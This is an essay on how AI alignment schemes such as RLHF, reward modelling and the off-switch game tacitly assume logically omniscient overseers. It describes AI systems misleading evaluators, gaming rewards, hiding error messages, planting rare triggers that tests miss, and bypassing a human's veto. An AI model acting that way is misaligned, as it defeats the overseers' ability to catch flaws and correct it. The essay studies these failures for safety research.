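# Assumptions of logical omniscience in AI alignment proposals

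## Logical omniscience and how to test an argument for it

Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows, including the result of every computation one could in principle run. A logically omniscient person who learned the rules of chess would immediately know whether White can force a win. No person or machine is logically omniscient, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists still model reasoners this way because the models are simple and support strong theorems.

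The idealisation matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most alignment proposals rely on an overseer, a person or a person with AI help, who judges, rewards or can stop an AI system. In reward modelling, developers train a model to predict human judgements of behaviour and then train an AI to score well by that model. In an assistance game, the human and the AI both try to maximise the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner. Other proposals use market prices to represent what people would conclude after long thought, or start from a mathematical description of an ideal decision-maker. The real people and machines in all these schemes are bounded reasoners, with limited time, memory and computation, who miss some consequences of what they know. Arguments that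 the schemes are safe often treat them as logically omniscient.

### A program with one bad input

Suppose an AI writes a program and submits it to an overseer for approval. The program takes a 40-bit input, so there are 2^40 possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. It behaves well on all but one. The overseer can read every line of the source code and knows the programming language.

In one sense the overseer has all the information she needs, because what the program does on each input follows from the code and the rules of the language, much as a theorem follows from axioms. A logically omniscient overseer would know the bad input as soon as she had read the code, but a real one has to search for it. If she runs the program on 1,000 inputs picked at random, her chance of hitting the bad one is about 9 in 10 billion. For an even chance, she would have to try half of all the inputs. Testing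 every input would take about 35 years at a thousand tests a second, or 13 days at a million a second. If the input grew from 40 binary digits to 80, the faster search would take about 38 billion years.

She could study the code instead of running it. What she learns depends on how the AI wrote the trigger. If one line compares the input with a fixed number, she can read the bad input in the code. If the line scrambles the input with a one-way function (easy to compute, very hard to reverse) before the comparison, she learns that the program may treat some input specially, but not which one.

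Her ignorance here is logical uncertainty, which means she has enough information to settle the question but has not done the reasoning. Empirical uncertainty means the evidence is missing. For example, the overseer cannot work out from the code which inputs users will type next month, or whether the file that goes into service will be the one she read. The code already determines the result of a test on a known input, so such a test reduces logical uncertainty, even though running a program feels like doing an experiment.

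### Closure of knowledge

Omniscience has two exact definitions, one in terms of knowledge and one in terms of probability. The first comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, where K(p) means "the agent knows that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* derives omniscience from two principles of the standard systems. Axiom K, or closure under known implication, is that if K(p) and K(p→q), then K(q). The rule of generalisation is that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. If q follows logically from p, then p→q is a theorem, so the agent knows it by generalisation. If the agent also knows p, then by axiom K it knows q, however long the proof of q from p is.

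Axiom K becomes a problem when it is applied repeatedly without limit. A single application seems harmless, since someone who knows that it is raining, and that rain cancels the match, presumably knows that there is no match. With unlimited applications, a person who could manage each step of a thousand-page proof counts as already knowing its last line. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) gives the example of first-year students who believe the Peano axioms, the usual basis of arithmetic, but don't believe Fermat's Last Theorem, which plausibly follows from them.

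Logicians cannot easily drop the axiom, because it follows from the usual account of knowledge. In that account, an agent knows p when p is true in every possible world the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, and the agent learns by ruling worlds out. If p entails q, every world without q is also a world without p, so an agent who has ruled out the worlds without p already knows q. Omniscience also comes in weaker grades. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven closure conditions. They range from knowing both halves of any "p and q" one knows, which is close to trivial, to knowing everything one's knowledge entails, which implies the other six. An argument about oversight may need only one of the weaker grades, so it helps to check which one.

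The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka saw the difficulty when he set out the logic in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). He wrote that we cannot infer that someone who knows p also knows q merely because q follows from p, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q".

### Coherence of probabilities

Most work on AI uses degrees of belief, for which the assumption of omniscience comes from the axioms of probability. A coherent Bayesian is someone whose degrees of belief obey those axioms and who updates them on evidence by Bayes's rule. Such a person must give every logical truth probability 1 and logically equivalent statements the same probability. A statement must therefore be at least as probable as any statement that entails it. In the example, once the overseer is certain of the code, she must give the statement "this program misbehaves on some input" probability 1 if it is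 true and 0 if it is false, even if 20% seems reasonable.

The usual argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to one statement and 0.4 to another, not knowing that the two are equivalent. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the first is true, and accept 40 cents to sell one worth a dollar if the second is true. The two tickets always pay out together, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. But to foresee the loss she would need to know that the statements are equivalent, and that may take a proof nobody has found.

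Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms for rational choice became standard, raised the problem of logical omniscience against his own theory. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she must compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Any sensible person would instead give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, but the theory counts this as incoherent. The same year, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed holding people to the axioms only so far as they know the relevant logical facts. Logical induction, a later attempt on the same problem, is a computable method of assigning probabilities to statements nobody has yet proved.

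### Why theorists keep the idealisation

Few defenders of these models think people are omniscient. Some of their defences are more useful than others to someone who has to approve a program.

Hintikka's own reply was that his logic describes what an agent could defend. If an argument the agent would accept shows that q follows from what he claims to know, it would be irrational for him to keep saying he does not know whether q. Jago objects that some entailments have no such argument, because some sentences are too long for anyone to parse and some people reject classical rules of inference. Requiring only that a proof exist would meet this objection but make his defence circular, since it would explain why an agent counts as knowing q by saying that q has a proof. By 1975 Hintikka had changed his approach and allowed "impossible possible worlds", which look possible to an agent who has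 not spotted the contradiction inside them. This describes the overseer fairly well. Given the code, the world in which her program is clean is logically impossible, but she cannot yet rule it out.

Many computer scientists instead read K(p) as implicit knowledge, the information an agent's state contains whether or not the agent can extract it. This reading is consistent and often useful, for example to an engineer asking what the messages received by one processor imply about the rest of a network. But it gives no reassurance about oversight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can hold agents responsible for answering queries from merely implicit knowledge, and an overseer who knows about the bad input only implicitly will still approve the program.

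The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended the possible-worlds model more boldly, as a consequence of what belief is. For him, a belief is a state that, under good conditions, tracks how the environment is, and everything p entails holds in any environment where p holds. He explained apparent failures of omniscience by saying that people may not realise which sentences express necessary truths, and that their minds may consist of separate compartments, each logically perfect but disconnected from the others. Bjerring and Tang grant him both ideas and argue that omniscience still follows. If one compartment contains all the premises and the simple rules of inference, it must also contain the conclusion, however long the derivation. The program is such a case, because the overseer can hold a short program and the rules of its language in mind all at once and may still have no idea where the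 bad input is.

That leaves the defence by usefulness, which seems to me the strongest.

Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, points out that scientists keep theories with known limits until they have something better, and that psychologists have made much progress by assuming that people learn as near-optimal Bayesians. He also says that the assumption fails when the reasoning problems are intractable. An overseer who checks the work of an AI more capable than she is will often face such problems, so the idealisation's success in easy cases is weak evidence that it will work in hers.

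### What free information is worth

A theorem about information shows the conflict between omniscience and oversight. Suppose that approving a clean program is worth 10 to the overseer, approving a flawed one is worth −90, and rejecting is worth 0. If she puts the chance of a flaw at 20%, approving has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so she rejects and gets 0. Now suppose she has a free test that always reveals whether there is a flaw. With probability 80% the program passes and she approves it, for 10. Otherwise she rejects it, for 0. Her expected value rises from 0 to 8, and this increase is the value of the information.

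For an ideal Bayesian the value of free information is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts, Hosiasson had anticipated it in a paper of 1931, and Frank Ramsey in a note he never published. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short version of the proof. Let A range over the available acts, S over the possible states of the world and e over the possible results of the test, and let U(A, S) be the utility of doing A in state S. Then:

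- Value of choosing now = max over A of [ sum over e and S of P(e|S) P(S) U(A, S) ]
- Value of choosing after the test = sum over e of [ max over A of ( sum over S of P(e|S) P(S) U(A, S) ) ]

Both lines add up the same quantities, but in the upper line the agent has to pick one act for all results, while in the lower line she can pick a different act for each result. Since she could still pick the same act every time, the lower sum is never smaller than the upper one.

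The gain is zero if every result would lead to the same act. This is true of the overseer's 1,000 random tests, because a clean run lowers her 20% probability by less than one part in a billion and she still rejects the program. The gain is also zero if the agent is already certain of the result, as an omniscient agent always is about a computation. The perfect test was worth 8 to the overseer only because of her 20% probability. If she were omniscient, the test would be worth nothing to her, because she would have worked out every consequence of the code and could not hold that probability.

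A logically omniscient listener would also learn nothing from the reasoning in a proof or an argument, insofar as it only draws out what her information already implies. *Imagine the Possibilities* (Jago, 2006) reaches this result using possible worlds. If information is a set of possible worlds, the logical consequences of an agent's information cannot inform that agent. The listener could still learn from the speaker, who might supply a premise she lacked, and the speaker's choice of argument might be evidence about the speaker's aims.

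People learn from reasoning, and not only in mathematics. In *Fact-Free Learning*, Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues discuss how people can be surprised by a pattern in facts they have had for years. They prove that finding a small set of variables that fits a body of data to a given degree is computationally hard, which partly explains why a person can have the data and miss the pattern. Any theory of persuasion, or of oversight by argument, therefore needs to assume a bounded listener from the start, because a debate would serve no purpose if its judge were an ideal Bayesian.

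A bounded listener may not meet the conditions on which the theorem's guarantee depends. According to Skyrms, the test must not change what it tests, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would, and the agent must be certain that she will update correctly and then choose the best act. The guarantee also depends on the decision theory. It fails in Richard Jeffrey's, which values an act partly by what the act is evidence for, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to agents whose probabilities are imprecise.

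Skyrms extends the result to opinions that change through thought alone, provided the agent trusts the process, meaning that on the supposition that her later probability for a statement will be r, her present probability for it must also be r. This condition is easy to accept for an hour of one's own careful thinking but much harder for an hour with a skilled advocate. Suppose the AI can produce an argument that would convince the overseer her program is clean whether or not it is. Without the argument, she rejects the program and gets 0. If she listens, she approves it, which by her own earlier estimate is worth −10. She would therefore do better not to hear the argument, even if listening took no time or effort.

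### Three questions for any proposal

An argument for a safety proposal rarely has "the overseer is logically omniscient" among its premises. The assumption tends to sit inside a phrase such as "has full access to the code" or "updates on the transcript". Three questions bring it out:

1. Which party has to know which consequences for the argument to hold?
2. Which step of the argument uses that knowledge?
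3. What remains of the conclusion when a bounded reasoner takes that party's place?

One argument is that an overseer who can read the whole program will not approve one that misbehaves. This assumes that the overseer is logically omniscient, because she has to know the program's output on 1.1 trillion inputs. The assumption enters at the step from being able to read the code to knowing what it does. Other arguments assume that the AI is logically omniscient, which leads to paradoxes because an AI that knows every consequence also knows its own next choice.

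The bounded overseer keeps a good guarantee against common faults but has almost none against rare ones. If the program misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 1,000 random tests will expose it with a probability above 99.99%. The probability falls to 63% if it misbehaves on one input in a thousand, and to the earlier figure of 9 in 10 billion if there is only a single bad input. This may be tolerable if the faults are accidents, but it leaves the overseer in a poor position if the AI that wrote the program designed it to pass the tests, because that AI would choose a rare trigger.

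A bounded reasoner can sometimes manage with less knowledge. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use epistemic logic to model people who supervise machines, with the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy device, as their case study. They accept that no operator can know everything a complex system might do, and ask instead that her knowledge be sound (what she takes herself to know is true) and adequate (she can always tell when the system's current behaviour is bad). They also hold that a realistic model must limit how many inferences she can make at a given moment. By this standard, the overseer must recognise a bad output when it appears but need not foresee the input that causes it. This demands far less of her, but it helps only if recognising the output takes few inferences and the harm can still be undone.

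There is no general formula for the third answer. Cryptographers have one for their own case. The product of two large primes determines the primes, so an omniscient eavesdropper could read any message whose secrecy depends on them, and engineers estimate security by working out how long a particular factoring algorithm would take. Thomason observes that this is far from a general theory of how hard it is to reach a conclusion from given evidence, and he doubts that anyone is close to one. The answer for each proposal therefore has to specify the search method and the limits on the number of tests and the length of the chain of inference.

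## Reward modelling: people can judge the behaviour they are shown

People can often tell a good result from a bad one even when they could not have produced either. Reward modelling relies on this ability. Usually the overseer (an "evaluator" or "labeller" in this literature) sees two behaviours at a time and picks the one she prefers. A reward model learns to predict her choices. It then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the AI by trial and error. Most chatbot developers use a version of this method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

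### Judging instead of demonstrating

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, base their case for reward modelling on two assumptions. The first is that an AI can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback. Most people manage to learn what others want, and machine learning has succeeded with concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

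If both hold, the overseer does not need to know how to do the task. In Go, she only has to see who won, and the learning algorithm works out which moves contributed to the result. This also lets the AI surpass her. An AI that copies demonstrations tends to stay near the level of the people it copies, whereas one that learns from results can find moves like the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended.

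Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives some support to the second assumption. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are harder to solve than to check in this way, which is the conjecture that P and NP differ.

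However, the analogy covers only half of what an overseer needs for safety. As with the round trip, anyone who has an input on which a program misbehaves can check this quickly by running the program, but there is usually no such quick check that a program behaves well on every input. Leike and colleagues accept that unaided people cannot judge some tasks, such as writing machine code or introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, and they propose training simpler AIs to help with the judging. They also warn that their research direction may fail.

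### Whose return goes into the formula

To turn choices into rewards, developers need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let G(A) be the return of behaviour A, meaning the total reward it earns from beginning to end. Then:

P(she prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in returns, and β measures how consistently she picks the better option. With β = 1, equal returns give a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives over 99%. The formula can also be inverted, so if she picks A 88% of the time, A's return must be 2 higher than B's. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) recounts the theorem that the choice probabilities for all pairs determine every return up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which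 behaviour is best.

The theorem assumes that G is the true return. A program's true return depends on what it does with every input, so the overseer's choices can follow it only if she has worked all of that out, which requires logical omniscience. The model allows for only random mistakes, which become rarer as the stakes rise, so under this formula a catastrophic flaw would be the easiest kind to notice.

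Suppose a plain program has a true return of 10. A second program has an extra feature that would make its return 13 without flaws, but a hidden flaw brings its true return down to −100. The overseer reads the second program's code and finds nothing wrong. She puts the chance of a flaw at 1 in 113, so she expects a return of 13 × 112/113 − 100 × 1/113 = 12.

If the formula uses the true returns, the chance that she prefers the flawed program is less than one in 10^47. If it uses the returns she believes in, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. A reward model trained on her choices will therefore rate the flawed program 2 points above the plain one, when it should rate it 110 points below. After 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is 2 with a standard error of about 0.3. After 10,000, the standard error falls to about 0.03, but the estimate is still 2.

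Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for an overseer who sees only part of what happened. They assume that she judges behaviour by the return she expects, given her beliefs, instead of the true return. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours whichever AI looks best to her. In one of their examples, an AI that installs software learns to hide the error messages.

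Extra judges don't help if they all make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. It also cites Kohli's finding that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Random mistakes do much less harm, because the better option still wins on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be swapped at random to halve the reward signal. But people's mistakes are often systematic. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which let errors through.

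Lang and colleagues describe an overseer who avoids the problem because she knows exactly how the AI chooses its actions and reasons as an ideal Bayesian about their effects. Her feedback would be right on average even if she observed nothing. They call this case unrealistic, but it shows what is wrong with the figure of 1 in 113. Before training, that may have been a fair estimate for programs that looked like this one. Training changes how often the AI produces flaws, and an ordinary overseer has no way to work out the new rate.

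### Seeing everything and still not knowing

The hidden error messages are a case of missing evidence, but the overseer of the flawed program had all of its code. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish a lack of evidence from a lack of competence. For the first, they recall an early experiment in which people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A second camera angle might have corrected them. For the second, they imagine an AI that submits a proof of a mathematical conjecture. The overseer can read every line and still lack the competence to tell whether the proof is correct, so further observation would not help.

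Their model describes a behaviour by its features, which are the properties the overseer cares about:

- True return = sum over features of (strength of the feature in the behaviour) × (value she puts on it)
- Believed return = sum over features of (strength she believes it has) × (value she puts on it)

In the example, she values the rival program at 13 and the feature "has the hidden flaw" at −113. The true strength of that feature is 1, which gives −100. She believes its strength is 1/113, which gives 12. She is quite clear about her values, and the whole error lies in the strength of one feature. Lang and Forré point out that the two strengths can differ even when she sees the entire behaviour, so an argument that moves from "she saw it all" to "her choices reflect the true return" has assumed that she can compute every feature. (Their remedy, a model of what she believes, belongs with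 other attempts to correct human error.)

### What labellers believe about the agent

Labellers can also be wrong about the AI's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one away from it. A labeller's preference for the short road helps a skilled driver, but may cause an unskilled one to drive off the cliff. In their version of the formula, people compare actions by how well they expect this particular agent to act afterwards.

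On this account, a labeller's ideal belief is one whose labels lead training to produce the best agent. To find it, she might have to know the environment and the learning algorithm well enough to predict the result of the training run, which would again require omniscience, here about a computation nobody has run yet. The researchers accept this and offer the ideal only as a reference point. They prove that if she misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 could lead to a loss of as much as 100. The proof assumes noiseless labels and an agent simple enough to obey all of them.

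They also simulated four agents on a small grid with cliffs, where an agent could slip and move at random. For an agent that never slipped, labels based on the correct belief about slipping led to an average return of 7.92, against 3.47 when the labeller thought it slipped half the time. For an agent that did slip half the time, the correct belief led to −7.36, against −8.45 when the labeller thought it never slipped. The correct belief did best for three of the four agents, but the agent that slipped 10% of the time did better with labels that assumed it never slipped.

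In the human study, the researchers collected preferences from 259 people about a simulated self-driving car. Some first watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The result is fair evidence that beliefs about the agent affect labels, but it only weakly indicates how large the effect is.

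### Evaluators with three minutes

None of this shows that training exploits the gap between how good an output looks and how good it is. The study most often cited as evidence that it does is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They trained small language models (7 billion parameters, from the Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder families) with RLHF and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. After RLHF, correctness had hardly changed in any of the three set-ups, but the evaluators' approval had risen.

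| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programming task comes closest to having an overseer who sees everything. In a pilot, the students wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the AI for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on them and still made more mistakes. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the AI misled people far less often.

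The question-answering results have not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the AI lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the passage. The AI therefore had little chance to become more accurate, and persuasion was the obvious way to gain reward. In the one set-up they reran, with the full text, a newer model and different prompting, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they gave the new model the shortened passages, accuracy dropped to near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return, so the cuts alone may not explain it.

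In a reply printed with the critique's LessWrong version, members of the original team said that cutting inputs is common in practice, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. That comparison is loose, because a person with three minutes can still look up the relevant paragraph, while a reward model without the passage has no evidence to reason from. The question-answering result is therefore weak evidence about whether ordinary training exploits limited reasoning. The programming result is better evidence, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The critics did not rerun the human study, so its finding that people approved many wrong answers when they had the passage and three minutes to use it still stands.

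Nobody appears to have repeated the human study since. The closest recent follow-up, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), tested twelve openly available models on 900 questions. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in models that had been through post-training (the stage that includes RLHF), but not in the others, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A scorer that used only surface features of the citations rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time. But contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, invention did not rise most where it was most tempting, and the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Whether a cited work exists is also an empirical question, which an overseer can settle by looking it up, so the study bears more on unchecked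 claims in general than on omniscience.

### Informed oversight and AI critics

As an example of the informed oversight problem, suppose an AI writing a program notices that a safety check can never run because it requires two conditions that cannot both hold. The overseer reads the same code but misses this logical fact, so her feedback cannot take it into account.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard that feedback on an AI's output should be as good as a person could give if she understood all the AI's reasons and had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". Such a person would be logically omniscient, or close to it. DeepMind's researchers treat this standard as a target and do not assume that real overseers meet it.

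The DeepMind researchers approach the target by having AIs do the searching. A lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI points to a few suspect lines, she can quickly judge whether they contain a flaw. There is some evidence that this works. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI critiques helped people find problems in written text, and another by McAleese and colleagues in which people with an AI critic caught more bugs than people without one.

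An imperfect critic can be enough to correct the ranking. Suppose it finds the flaw in the rival program with probability q and never raises a false alarm. The overseer rejects the rival program when the critic finds the flaw, and otherwise prefers it 88% of the time, as before. Overall she prefers it with probability 0.88 × (1 − q), which falls below one half once q exceeds about 43%. Above that threshold, the reward model ranks the two programs correctly, although it still badly underestimates the gap. But q differs between kinds of flaw. Training against this critic would discourage the kinds it usually finds and continue to reward those it finds less than 43% of the time. A trigger behind a one-way function could be among the latter, since even a critic as capable as the AI that wrote the program might be unable to work out the bad input.

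The DeepMind researchers add that people may come to rely too much on a persuasive assistant, and that an AI may act for reasons it cannot put into words. A critique can also be wrong, and one response is to have another AI criticise it, which leads to the proposal known as debate. Leike and colleagues propose using each generation of AIs to help judge the next, but leave open whether mistakes would accumulate.

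### Where checking is feasible

Reward modelling still offers a guarantee when the overseer is bounded. Suppose her estimate of the return is within e of the true return for every behaviour the AI could produce. Then an AI that does as well as possible by her judgement falls short of the best achievable true return by at most 2e, because she overrates its behaviour by at most e and underrates the best behaviour by at most e. She can bring e close to zero for a program with an 8-bit input by running all 256 cases, or for a round trip by tracing it on a map. But e has to cover everything the AI could do. She overrated the flawed program by 112, so if the AI could produce even one such program, e would be at least 112 and the guarantee would be worthless.

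An overseer who knows what she has not checked can also allow for it. If she assumed a 10% chance that code she could not follow hid the flaw, she would value the rival program at 1.7 and choose the plain one more than 99.9% of the time. Any probability above 2.7% would make her favour the plain program. She can do this without omniscience, as long as she keeps an honest record of what she has verified. However, she will also turn down good programs that are too complicated for her, and one reason for judging results was the hope of getting solutions beyond human ability, like Move 37.

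## Assistance games: a human who knows her own goals and an AI that defers to her

Reward modelling rewards an AI according to the overseer's judgement of its work, so a flaw she misses doesn't reduce its reward. In an assistance game, the AI works towards her true reward function instead. Because it has to learn that function from her behaviour, it has a reason to let her stop it. If it got a flawed program past her, it would do badly on its own objective even if she never found out.

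Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, present this as a major advantage over RLHF, because the AI's success depends on the true reward and not on feedback about it. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. On this view the human doesn't have to spot every flaw, since an AI with the right objective would look for flaws itself. But her behaviour must still carry reliable information about what is good for her, and this requirement introduces the assumption of omniscience.

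### The game and its solution

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a person's reward function by watching her act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two faults in it. An AI that watched someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have some. The method also assumes that she acts as if the AI weren't there, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone how to make it.

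Their alternative, CIRL, is a game between a human H and an AI R. It has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to each player
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ that describes the human's goals
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which both players receive
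- P₀(s₀, θ), the starting probabilities, which both players know
- γ, which discounts later rewards as before

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose actions and receive the same reward. If they are cooking together, θ could be the dish she wants. She cannot announce it, because the game is meant for situations in which people have trouble putting their goals into words.

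A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected total reward. When both players have private information, general algorithms for finding such a pair take doubly exponential time. In CIRL only the human has private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the AI an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The coordinator then sees which action the human takes and updates the probability of each goal.

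The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden, and it has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The AI's half of an optimal solution therefore depends only on the current state and the probabilities the AI currently assigns to the values of θ. The problem is still large because the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| rules to choose from at every step, which is more than a million with four human actions and ten possible goals.

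The shared reward leads the human to teach the AI without anyone programming this in. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies, after which the AI makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the AI would infer from two staples that she mostly wants staples and would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the AI makes 50 of each, worth 50. The optimal solution is for her to make one of each, which loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the AI's.

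The researchers also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The AI learned the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. The humans were also simulated, so the experiment shows that teaching would help, but not that people teach this way.

### Four separate assumptions

The optimal solution depends on four assumptions, and a person or machine could meet some of them without the others:

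1. The human knows θ.
2. She can compute what θ implies for each action.
3. Both players find the optimal joint policy and follow it.
4. The AI updates its probabilities for θ exactly, by Bayes's rule.

The first assumption concers her goals and the second concerns consequences. In the example of the program with one bad input, her goal may be as simple as "the program should never misbehave". She can know this goal perfectly without knowing whether running the program would serve it. A logically omniscient human who knew her goal and had read the code would know this too, so it is easy to treat the two assumptions as one. Even in the stapling example, she has to work out how the AI will interpret two staples and what it will then make.

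Knowing θ is not trivial for the human either, since a complete reward function ranks situations she has never thought about. A further problem is whether an AI can infer her goals from flawed behaviour.

The third assumption requires a person to follow her half of a plan that she may never have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality", but they suggest that the solution might still help train people to be better teachers.

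### Why the AI leaves its off switch alone

An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Earlier work on shutdown had tried to make the AI indifferent to being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed that uncertainty about the human's goals can give the AI a reason to let her keep the off switch.

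The AI has a plan whose value to the human is U. She knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing her. This is worth the average of U.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- Propose the plan and wait. She can then allow it, for U, or switch the AI off, for 0.

A rational human allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than either other option, and it is strictly better than both if the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

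Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI waits, the human allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4 is the AI's incentive to leave the off switch working.

The researchers compare their result to the theorem that free information never hurts, with the human's decision as the information. This explains why the AI's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty. If the AI is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from her, and waiting for her decision is optimal only if she never makes a mistake.

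### What her veto reveals

Inferring the sign of U, the plan's value to her, from her veto assumes that she is logically omniscient. In the off-switch game her private information is U, whereas in CIRL it is θ, which describes her goals. To get from θ to U, she has to work out what the plan would do and then judge the result by her goals. The theorem assumes that she has already done this for whatever plan the AI proposes.

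A bounded human can act only on her estimate of U. The overseer in the reward-modelling example estimated the value of a flawed program at 12 when its true value was −100. If an AI had proposed that program and waited for her decision, she would have allowed it, and the AI could have inferred from her permission only that her estimate was above zero.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that allows for this. It has separate error rates for good and bad plans, and the AI's beliefs about U can take any form. Let b be the share of bad plans she blocks and g the share of good plans she blocks. In the example:

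Value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − g) × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − b) × 10

| Bad plans she blocks | Good plans she blocks | Value of waiting | The AI's best option (acting gives 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6 | Wait |
| 30% | 0% | 3.2 | Wait |
| 30% | 25% | 1.7 | Bypass her |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | Bypass her |

The second row shows that a bounded human can miss most of the bad plans and the AI will still defer to her, because each of her vetoes prevents a loss and none forfeits a gain. Vetoing good plans weakens the AI's incentive to defer. If she blocks 30% of the bad plans, the AI still defers when she blocks up to 20% of the good ones. At 25%, it expects to serve her better by bypassing her.

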